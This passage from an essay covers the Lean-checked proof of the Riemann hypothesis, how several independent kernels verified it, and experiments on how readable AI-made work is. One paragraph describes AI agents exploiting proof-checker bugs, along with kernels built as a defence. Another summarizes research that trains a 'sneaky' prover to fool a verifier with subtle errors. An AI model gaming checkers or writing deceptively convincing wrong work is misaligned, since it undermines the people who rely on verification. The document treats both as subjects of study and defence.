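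A Lean proof can pass the checker without proving the theorem people care about, because the Lean statement may not match that theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot that quickly, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. During the wave of AI mathematics in September and October, the company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exceptional groups.

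The Riemann hypothesis was much easier, because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted. In ordinary notation it is

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq -2,-4,-6,\dots,\quad s\neq 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

The condition $s\neq1$ is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. A number theorist can check this line in a minute, and it is the only part of the archive that anyone has to read to know what Alpöge proved about the zeta function.

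Even compiling the code can be hard. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's earlier formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 processor cores. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without an error by the afternoon of its release. His running log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the exported proof at about 62 gigabytes. Dozens of people soon reported producing the same file.

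Volunteers also checked whether the code proves that statement, because a long archive could redefine a term along the way or contain a hidden assumption of the result it was supposed to prove. They put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and ran two independent programs to compare it with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's archive. The two statements matched. The proof also relied only on the three axioms that Lean mathematics normally uses.

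An AI agent told to prove a theorem might find it easier to exploit a bug in the proof checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) links to two reports from August 2026 on bugs in Lean's kernel, the program that checks its proofs, and notes that AI agents are very effective at finding such flaws. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked to, but he helped build a kernel called con-leche as a defence. It comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided set theory is consistent.

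Sutherland ran con-leche on the full export, and it accepted the proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Nanoda, a separately written kernel, accepted it in 28 minutes. A third, lean4lean, stopped on five files because they exceeded its step limit, and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The older copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof.

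Claude also wrote con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, so the same family of models produced both the proof and one of its checkers. This would be a serious weakness if con-leche were the only checker, but a false proof would also have had to get past Lean's official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, which don't share code.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published on 21 November, states that Lean's developers and users have full confidence in the proof. Hales's referees spent four years on his proof of the Kepler conjecture and ended up 99% certain. The profession reached a firmer conclusion about the Riemann Hypothesis proof in about a day, and nobody needed to understand the argument.

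A rival proof shows how this speed helps a machine-checked proof compete. On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Vakil posted it a year earlier than planned, and that an expert had already been reading it for months. About eight hours later Vakil added that several people had told him of problems they had found with the help of AI models. Masullo's draft was still in doubt after months of reading, whereas the archive was certain within a day even though nobody could read it. The draft lost because of its problems, but even a correct 940-page paper would have taken much longer than the archive to win the same trust.

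### From 17 million lines to 76,000

People immediately started looking for the argument inside the archive. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas with checks dated from the day of the release, divides the proof into fourteen components and outlines how they fit together.

The hard part is proving that, over long stretches, a weighted count of primes can't exceed its expected value by much more than the square root of $x$. A zero with real part greater than ½ would produce a wave, of the kind described above, that eventually broke this limit, so no such zero exists. The zeta function also has a mirror symmetry, so a zero with real part 0.4 would need a partner with real part 0.6. Ruling out zeros to the right of ½ therefore rules out zeros to the left, leaving only the line where the real part is ½.

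Number theorists know the last two steps well. The first step is new and relies on chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. A chain contains about $\sqrt{x}$ lifts, or about a million when $x$ is a trillion.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, produced a 164-page guide within a day of the release and a 265-page version the day after, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the guide shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the limit on the prime count and some facts it proves from the published literature. The guide reduces the limit to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but doesn't prove any of them outright, so it doesn't prove the limit. It also records what it takes from the Lean code.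 A reader can learn from the guide what the proof has to establish, but still has to trust the kernel for the central part.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, an Anthropic researcher, released *grh-lean*, a complete rewriting of the proof that he had made with colleagues and Claude. It comes in two editions. The compact one is as short as they could make it, and the readable one has a clearer structure, documentation and a guide for finding one's way around. Jay gives these sizes:

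| Version | Lines of code | All lines, with comments and blanks | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 15 million | 17.4 million | 175,187 |
| Readable edition | about 300,000 | 477,000 | 801 |
| Compact edition | about 76,000 | 113,000 | 792 |

Jay puts the reduction at 99.56%, a factor of about 229, but that compares all the lines of the original with only the code in the compact edition. Comparing code with code gives a factor of nearly 200, and comparing all lines gives 154. The readable edition is about 50 times shorter than the original when counting only code and 36 times shorter when counting all lines. Compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, while the compact edition takes an hour or two on a good desktop computer. Rubinstein checked that the compact edition's five main theorems are identical to the original's, and all six kernels he ran on it accepted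 the proof.

At ten seconds a line and 40 hours a week, a person would need more than 20 years to read the original and about five weeks to read the code of the compact edition. Yet the edition that Sernau's team made for people is four times as long as the compact one, because people need intermediate results and explanations of where the argument is going. The difference, some 224,000 lines of code, is a rough measure of how much length legibility added here. The extra lines make the theorem no less true, and a computer can check them in hours.

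Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The estimate assumes that Alpöge's written version ran to 250,000 pages, a figure he later admitted was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) instead gives about 60,000 pages. At that length, the original has about 245 lines of code per written page, and the compact edition corresponds to about 310 pages. That may be too low, since compact code fits more into each line, but a few hundred pages is normal for a major proof in number theory.

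Newer attempts followed within days. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the end of November, presents the whole argument in ordinary mathematical writing. Olga Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), which appeared on 2 December, builds on Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide to give a short derivation of the hypothesis, but leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. Like Rubinstein's guide, it makes the surrounding argument readable but leaves a gap in the hard part. Many mathematicians want that gap filled. When the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, hundreds of them crowded into the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

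The archive contains thousands of definitions with names such as "large unramified exponents", which suggest what the definitions are supposed to mean. These names work as an after-the-fact explanation, and the kernel doesn't check whether they are accurate. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) considers the concern that one of the definitions might be a condition that everything satisfies. Such a definition can't make the final theorem false, because the kernel checks that each step follows and the final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions. But it could badly mislead someone reading the code, who would believe that the proof had established something difficult at a point where it had established nothing.

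The same goes for a paper that accompanies a Lean proof. In September an OpenAI model solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Torres summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the one in the paper. Someone who studied the paper would have understood a different argument from the one the computer checked.

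### Why nobody could read it

The proof is hard to understand partly because the mathematics is hard. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and few people know all of that. But difficulty can't explain most of the 17 million lines, since five days of work removed more than 99% of them.

The archive's code was long-winded, but nearly all of it was needed. Volunteers tried deleting everything the final theorems did not use and found that this would save only about 8%, Jay reports. The final argument made up only 6.6% of the code. Most of the rest built tools that the argument needs, many of them standard mathematics that nobody had yet put into Lean.

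Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that the long-windedness comes from giving agents no task beyond getting a proof past the kernel. Andrew Wiles's proof dates from the 1990s, and specialists understand it well. In August 2026 a group of Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line Lean version in eleven days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. It used 29,500 of the 30,300 intermediate theorems the agents had proved, so there was little waste there either. According to Anthropic, people wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of the Lean, the statement of the goal. The Fermat archive is three quarters as long as the Riemann one, although people already had a readable proof.

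People can give AI systems a different task. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) describes how a team, partly using an AI system called Gauss, formalized Maryna Viazovska's solution to a sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions in just over 200,000 lines. Her proof is easier to formalize than Wiles's, so the two are only roughly comparable. But mathematicians had started the project with a detailed blueprint for the eight-dimensional case, and they cared how the result looked.

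Alpöge has more or less confirmed this. In posts on X quoted by Landymore, he wrote that he finds big numbers "extremely hilarious", and that since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, he had set out to make the archive long. He added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". He was joking, so it is hard to know how seriously to take the posts, but they fit the evidence from Sernau's rewriting. It would be odd to attribute the archive's length to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

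The race for priority seems a better explanation of why he released it in that state. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows Alpöge's own timeline, which starts on 6 October with a technique in OpenAI's big release that day and ends on 16 November, four days before the announcement. OpenAI had published one of the starting points and had a model that could prove hundreds of hard theorems. Someone in Alpöge's position could reasonably fear that somebody else would finish first if he spent a year writing a good paper.

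Until recently, hurrying would not have helped, because no one would have believed an unreadable proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow had already noticed the change in September. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, describes mathematicians using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing an explanation that others can understand. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, held back a result because Lean had not finished checking it. By 2026 a mathematician could get credit once Lean's kernel had checked a proof, without first needing readers. Hales did need them in 1998, and his proof's unreadability held it up for years.

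### Hundreds of proofs at once

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The next day it withdrew three over a sign error, none of which had Lean code. Others may also be wrong, since mathematicians have had time to read only a fraction of the rest.

Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that came with Lean code and found that for about 38 (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Buzzard had no reason to think that the remaining code would fail his tests, but five weeks after the release nobody had run the tests systematically.

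Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture in theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of many variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions that mention three variables each. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ combinations, and most researchers believed the hypothesis, which is that any method must take a time that grows exponentially with $n$. The refutation came with a Lean proof, and Fortnow reported within days that researchers had already posted simpler arguments, so the machine's first proof was far from the simplest, as with Sernau's rewriting.

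This pattern is encouraging because an unreadable proof can lead to a readable one. It is much easier to look for a better proof when you know the theorem is true and already have a complete, if clumsy, proof of it. Mathematicians have always simplified each other's proofs, and the four-colour list shrank from nearly 2,000 arrangements to 633. But that took some twenty years, and the result was still too long for a person to check. The 200-terabyte proof about red and blue numbers may never become readable.

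### What mathematicians want from a proof

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, treats understanding as a matter of degree. On the day of Alpöge's release, he ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The first, about an idealised fluid, had a paper people could read. The second, about a more realistic fluid, had a paper that was technically readable and followed a strategy experts had expected, but it still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof was the least digested. Tao expected it to take some time to digest, though he thought having a human author to talk to would help.

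Tao's *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026) proposes an experiment in using AI to enhance people's understanding of mathematics "rather than substitute for it". TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that, only weeks earlier, he had predicted that people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. The proof came far sooner than that, and long before the understanding he would have expected to come with it.

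As soon as he heard about the proof, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected it to stand, because he considers a Lean certificate the strongest check there is. But Torres quotes his view that "mathematicians of course won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean". Although Aaronson considers the theorem's truth settled, he thinks that distilling the ideas in the proof will take years.

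The mathematician David Bessis thinks his profession is partly responsible for this problem. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he argues that mathematicians created value by introducing new concepts, but the rules of the trade let them earn a living only from theorems. This worked because hardly any person could prove a deep theorem without first developing a new way of thinking, so the theorem was good evidence of the thinking. An online commentary on the essay, also called *The Fall of the Theorem Economy*, describes theorem-proving as a proxy for the growth of human understanding, and argues that AI makes that proxy fail. According to its subtitle, AI could "destroy mathematics and barely touch it", meaning that the jobs and prizes could disappear while the work of reaching the understanding people wanted would remain.

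Bessis's argument explains Alpöge's release better than any claim that machines are biased toward unreadable proofs. If a profession rewards whoever first proves a theorem, and a computer can certify the theorem in a day, then explaining it goes unrewarded. Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, reacted similarly when Claude formalized it in eleven days. According to The Next Web, he said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

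Mathematicians are already doing the unpaid work for the Riemann hypothesis, which is the obvious reply to Bessis. Rubinstein released his first guide in a day, and more than a hundred volunteers were going through the archive before Sernau's version appeared. But this is the most famous problem in mathematics, and anyone who explains the proof well will become famous too. It is less clear who will volunteer for the other several hundred manuscripts.

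### Did unreadability help the proof win?

Machine-made proofs are clearly spreading, which is the first part of the test. In about three months they settled Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the Navier–Stokes problem, 3-SAT and the Riemann hypothesis. They are also harder to read than what they replace, at least when first released. Even the Navier–Stokes proof, which came with a paper, needed more work before Tao would call it properly written.

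Nothing suggests that the Riemann proof succeeded because its argument was beyond human understanding. Sernau's team preserved all five theorems in a far shorter text, so the 17 million lines were avoidable. Skipping the explanation helped Alpöge win. Waiting for the readable edition would have delayed him by five days, or somewhat more without the volunteers' early work on the archive. Waiting until he could write a proper paper might have taken months or years. If a competitor was close behind, he could probably have waited for the readable edition and still won, but not for the paper. Competition therefore did select against legibility here, but because explaining a proof takes time, not because illegible proofs work better.

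That makes the loss easier to repair than in a trading model, because the theorem will still be true if someone explains it later, but someone has to return to do it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is generally optimistic about AI but warns that a rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage. AI systems are already building on code that few people have read. Axiom's theorem about finite simple groups imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, the AI-written library, and according to Buzzard, the strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it.

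## Controlled experiments: how well people follow and maintain machine-made work

The agents that wrote the Riemann archive seem to have had one task, producing a proof the kernel would accept, and nobody could read the result. Two years earlier, OpenAI researchers had also trained a model for a single goal, but on grade-school math word problems, where almost anyone can act as the reader.

### Training a model only to be right

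Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, started with a language model from the GPT-4 family that wrote out its working much as a person would. They then trained it by rewarding only correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the working grew longer as the model began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the working was largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

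To measure the effect on readers, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors could reliably tell which of the original model's solutions were correct. They were noticeably slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems that the model often got wrong, which most need checking.

The researchers then tried to keep the working readable by having models play a game. A *prover* writes solutions, and a *verifier*, a much smaller model, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The verifier stands in for a person checking the work of a more capable machine. The prover has two roles. When told to be helpful, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and when told to be sneaky, for wrong ones that do. If $v$ is the verifier's score for a solution and $\bar v$ is the average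 for its batch, the reward is

$$\begin{cases}v-\bar v & \text{if } v>\bar v \text{ and the answer suits the role}\\-(v-\bar v) & \text{if } v>\bar v \text{ and the answer does not suit the role}\\-1 & \text{if } v\le\bar v\end{cases}$$

A helpful prover does worst when it makes a wrong answer look very convincing. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions from both roles, and the prover then had to persuade or fool the new verifier.

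In later rounds the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtle. In one problem, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons would do. Every other step is valid, and a reader with 45 seconds could easily miss the error.

By the end, contractors could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the helpful prover was much more accurate than the original. It was still less accurate than the model trained only to be right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model, a loss of a quarter of the right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". It is one of the few direct measurements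 of how much accuracy is lost by making solutions legible.

The size of the verifier mattered too. When it was as large as the prover, the answers were good but the working was hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily exploit the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, though they can't rule out that they chose poor training settings. The result is a warning against relying on Choi's hope that machines will keep code simple because other machines have to read it.

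### A clean copy

Twenty points may overstate how much accuracy a model must give up to be checkable. The prover used the same text to find the answer and to explain it, whereas people often work on scrap paper and then write a clean copy. Kim and Lee tried separating the two steps with much smaller models. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's working so that a verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer.

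The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right. A single model trained with a version of OpenAI's game got 22.3%, an even larger loss of accuracy. With the translator, the figure was 56.9%, so producing a readable copy barely reduced accuracy, although it required training and running a second model.

Kim and Lee did not test the clean copies on people. Readers would have a difficult job, because the translator nearly always keeps the solver's answer, right or wrong, and about 43% of the copies therefore end in a wrong answer. The translator also writes its explanation after the fact, and that explanation has to match the solver's answer but not its reasoning. This is harmless in arithmetic, where a valid derivation proves the answer however the solver found it. It would matter if a company ran the solver's version of a program and gave its staff the translator's version to read.

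Much of the work on checking models' answers assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption, because a person may make mistakes even when carrying out a prescribed check.

### Taking over code written with AI

Programmers need readable code for more than deciding whether a solution is correct. Experiments with programmers have also measured how easily developers can work on code that someone else produced, how well people understand code that a machine has just written for them, and whether they learn a skill while a machine helps. Results on these measures can differ. For example, a developer might paste in code without understanding it, and a colleague might still find that code easy to extend.

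The most reassuring evidence is about the colleague who takes over the code. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) recruited 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. About half added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. The other 75 each received one of the resulting programs and extended it without AI.

Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, against 173 for those who inherited code written without AI. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.56). The finished programs did not differ significantly on CodeHealth, a readability measure that Borg's employer sells. These times exclude developers who gave up, but 40 finished with AI-assisted code and 35 with code written without AI, so neither kind seems to have made many more of them quit.

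The experiment was too small to show that the two kinds of code are equally easy to take over. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in this phase, and with 75 they had about a 17% chance of detecting a small effect. Nearly half of all participants also worked in more than one sitting, and many of them had to estimate their time afterwards.

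That uncertainty is large enough to change whether AI assistance saves a company time overall. AI assistants cut the median time for writing the original feature by 30.7%. At the slow end of the interval, extending AI-assisted code would take 22% longer than extending code written without AI. If each later change were as much work as the original feature, and people made the changes without AI, two changes would use up the whole saving. At the fast end, each later change would add to the saving.

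Developers also did much to shape the AI-assisted code before they handed it over. One of them, with 30 years' experience, compared the assistant to a knowledgeable but lazy partner whose "hacky answers" needed constant correction. The four heaviest users each added more than 2,000 lines, while nobody without AI added more than 660. Two of those four had the highest CodeHealth scores, so their files were clear, but there was much more to read. The work dates from late 2024, and Borg and colleagues saw nobody hand the entire task to an autonomous agent. Code that an agent writes and nobody corrects might be harder to take over.

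### Understanding code one has just accepted

*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at Oregon State University in which 15 graduate students worked on an unfamiliar sports website of about 3,800 lines of code. The students added one feature without AI, then a similar one with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. After each, they answered questions about the program, such as how the site would behave if a particular block of code were removed.

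With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the task in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their average score on the questions was about the same, at 7.27 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.86 without it (p = 0.59). One student passed every test by pasting in Copilot's first answer and scored 5 out of 15 on the questions.

All the students used Copilot second, when they already knew the website, so the study probably overstates how much time Copilot saved. Familiarity with the website should also have raised their comprehension scores, so the lack of any improvement is a little more worrying than it looks. But with 15 students, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

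After writing or inserting code, the students who understood the program best went back to look at it 4.7 times as often as the others. The others spent almost three times as large a share of their session reading Copilot's replies. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether checking helped students understand or whether those who already understood more were readier to check.

A study using a larger program found a similar result. Alakmeh and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code*, asked developers to make a change across five files in a 35,000-line codebase. One group could use ChatGPT and the web, and the other only the web. According to Qiao and colleagues' summary, the two groups understood the code about equally well.

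Coding agents, which edit the program directly, seem to harm understanding more than chatbots do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur et al., 2026) compared people who built a web application with an agent to people who used a chatbot but wrote the code themselves. Agent users did better on the initial task but substantially worse on questions about their own code. Novices with the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well.

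The researchers then took the agent away and asked everyone to extend what they had built. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they started with more working code. Among people whose first versions had worked equally well, those who had used the agent did worse. That comparison is hard to interpret, since someone who gets the first task right without an agent is probably a better programmer to begin with.

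People also understood more when the agent wrote simpler code, so the form of the code seems to matter as well as who wrote it. Balepur and colleagues suggest including readability measures in agents' training. Such training would resemble OpenAI's game and might similarly reduce performance, but nobody seems to have measured this effect for coding agents.

### Learning while a machine helps

The clearest harm appears when people are trying to learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 developers to work with or without a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

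Developers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin report 17%. The difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). If scores follow a bell curve, the average developer who used the assistant did worse than about 77% of those who didn't. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because people working alone ran into and had to fix more errors.

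Whether AI made people faster depended on the task. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was faster, partly because the others struggled with Python syntax unrelated to Trio. After the researchers added syntax hints for the main study, the two groups did not differ significantly in speed. The AI group scored lower on the quiz both times.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the developers with AI by how they had used it:

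| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
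| Had it find or fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people in the top row worked almost exactly like those who delegated everything, except that they asked about the code afterwards. If the questions made the difference, asking them would be an easy remedy. But the two groups had only two and four people, who chose their own methods, and curious people may both ask more questions and learn more anyway.

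The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so inexperience doesn't explain the AI group's lower scores. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because using an agent takes less of the hard thinking that people often had to put into their questions to the chat assistant.

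The effect may not be limited to programming. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people could request AI help only during the middle phase. Those who requested help did worse once it was no longer available. People also asked for help more often when it cost them less.

### Finding faults in an agent's changes

There seems to be no published controlled trial of how many faults people catch when they review agents' work. A company that relies on such review needs to know this.

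The closest experiment is *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), in which 35 people looked for small changes planted in three kinds of code. They took an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds on code they had written alone, 2 minutes 33 seconds on code they had produced with a language model, and 4 minutes 8 seconds on code they had never seen. They also found the most changes in the code they had written alone and the fewest in the unfamiliar code. Producing code with a model left them knowing it less well than if they had written it alone, but much better than if they had never seen it.

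Memory of the original played an important part in these results. Someone reviewing an agent's new code has no correct original to remember, because any fault has been there from the start. The reviewer is therefore closer to the stranger's position. Memory also fades, so the advantage of having written the code might be smaller after six months.

Records of ordinary code reviews are weak evidence of how well people follow machine-made code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The AI-generated code may have been harder to follow, but it may also have contained more mistakes, or reviewers may have trusted it less. An experiment could separate these explanations by planting the same faults in both kinds of code, but it would have to be large. If reviewers caught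 60% of the faults in human-written code and 50% in AI-generated code, the experiment would need roughly 400 planted faults in each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Borg and colleagues found no sign that AI made code harder to maintain, while Shen and Tamkin found that it made developers worse at debugging. Both findings can be right. A language model trained on human code tends to write ordinary-looking programs that a competent stranger can read. But the person who accepted such a program didn't write it, and may know little more about it than the stranger does. If they were also supposed to learn by writing it, they have missed that practice.

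AI-assisted code from late 2024 therefore gives little reason to worry about legibility in the strict sense. People knew less about the code, even though it was readable. This widens the gap between the code an organisation runs and the code its people understand, which is sometimes called comprehension debt. OpenAI's arithmetic experiment is the exception, because the text itself became unreadable. OpenAI rewarded only correct answers in that experiment, just as developers do when they train coding models only on whether their programs pass tests.

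Experiments usually end long before people would need any understanding they have lost. Most of these sessions lasted an hour or two, and they used programs far smaller than a bank's or an airline's and AI models that newer ones have since surpassed. Better models could write clearer code, or they could do so much of the work that people stop looking at it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' usage data mostly track people applying skills they already have, while the studies that can measure new learning are too small to show what is happening across a profession.

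Participants also took the tests of understanding without AI, a restriction employers would rarely impose. If an agent can explain and repair its own code, a developer's poor understanding of that code may cost the company nothing for years. It becomes expensive when a person has to catch the agent's mistake or fix a fault the agent can't. The experiments measure how prepared people would be for these situations, but not how often they occur.

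None of these experiments included a market in which careful teams could lose customers to quick ones. Shen and Tamkin's study came closest to competitive pressure, because developers were paid a flat $150 and told to finish as fast as possible. The four who delegated everything averaged 19.5 minutes, and the two who stopped to ask about the code averaged 24. An employer who saw only the finished programs and the times would have hired from the faster group, despite its score of 39%.

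## Repository data and surveys: what has happened to code in use

Software companies, unlike the people in those experiments, can lose customers to a faster rival. Code repositories also record much of their work, storing every saved change with its date and author.

### How much of the code AI writes

Leading AI laboratories report that AI now writes most of their new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google (2026) put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April, compared with 50% the previous autumn, and added that engineers approve all of it. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference that AI writes about 80% of the company's code. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, an engineer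 at Anthropic, as saying that he shipped 22 changes one day and 27 the day before, each written entirely by Claude.

These percentages measure different things. Anthropic counts lines that reach production and that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experiments. The lower number probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing misses some lines and the lines not credited to Claude include code that other programs generate. Brockman was estimating aloud, and he said it was hard to know what AI wasn't writing. All three companies sell coding models, so they benefit from reporting high numbers.

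Outside the laboratories, the estimates are lower. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their code in 2025 (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports 47% from a later survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Both numbers are rough guesses because few people track this.

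Repository data provide a better count. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that others can inspect before somebody merges it into the program. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the annual report of the largest site for hosting code, covers both public and private projects. More than 40% of September's pull requests began as an agent's draft, compared with 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The number of agent-drafted requests grew about sixfold over the same period. Together, these figures imply that the total grew about two and a half times and that the number of requests not drafted by agents grew by something like 80%. Agents' share therefore rose without a visible drop in what people submitted, though some of the other requests will contain AI code that a person pasted in.

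Counts based on agents' signatures are lower, since many agents leave none. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found an agent's public mark on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests at the end of November. AI World (2026) found that, among a million repositories of critical open-source software, the share with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. The level depends on the counting method, but the displacement of human-written code is well established.

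### Line by line, it reads about as well

Atlassian sells project-management software and a coding agent called RovoDev. In *Code Readability in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), Atlassian compared its engineers' code with code from RovoDev, which ran on GPT-4 at the time. The comparison covered 144 real tasks and 250 files in six programming languages. The differences were negligible in Java, Kotlin, Go and Scala, but the agent's code was slightly longer and a little less maintainable in TypeScript and Python.

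The company was testing its own product, and its measures were formulas. One of them, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of decisions in a piece of code plus one. A routine that sorts three numbers with three if-statements scores 4, even if somebody renames the variables to mislead the reader. The 118 practitioners in Atlassian's survey were not very worried either. About 39% thought AI code was more readable than human code, 34% thought it was about the same, and 81% said readability still mattered.

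Anthropic's staff disagree, but many think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by May 2026. They too are judging their employer's product, but their impression fits the experiment by Borg and colleagues, in which developers had no clear difficulty taking over AI-assisted code.

### Faults that stay

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed AI-written code after it entered real projects. They collected 302,579 commits signed by one of five assistants, from 6,299 public repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". They checked the files before and after each commit using static analysis, which scans code for known bad patterns without executing it. They attributed a problem to the assistant only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. Then they checked whether the problem was still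 in the latest version.

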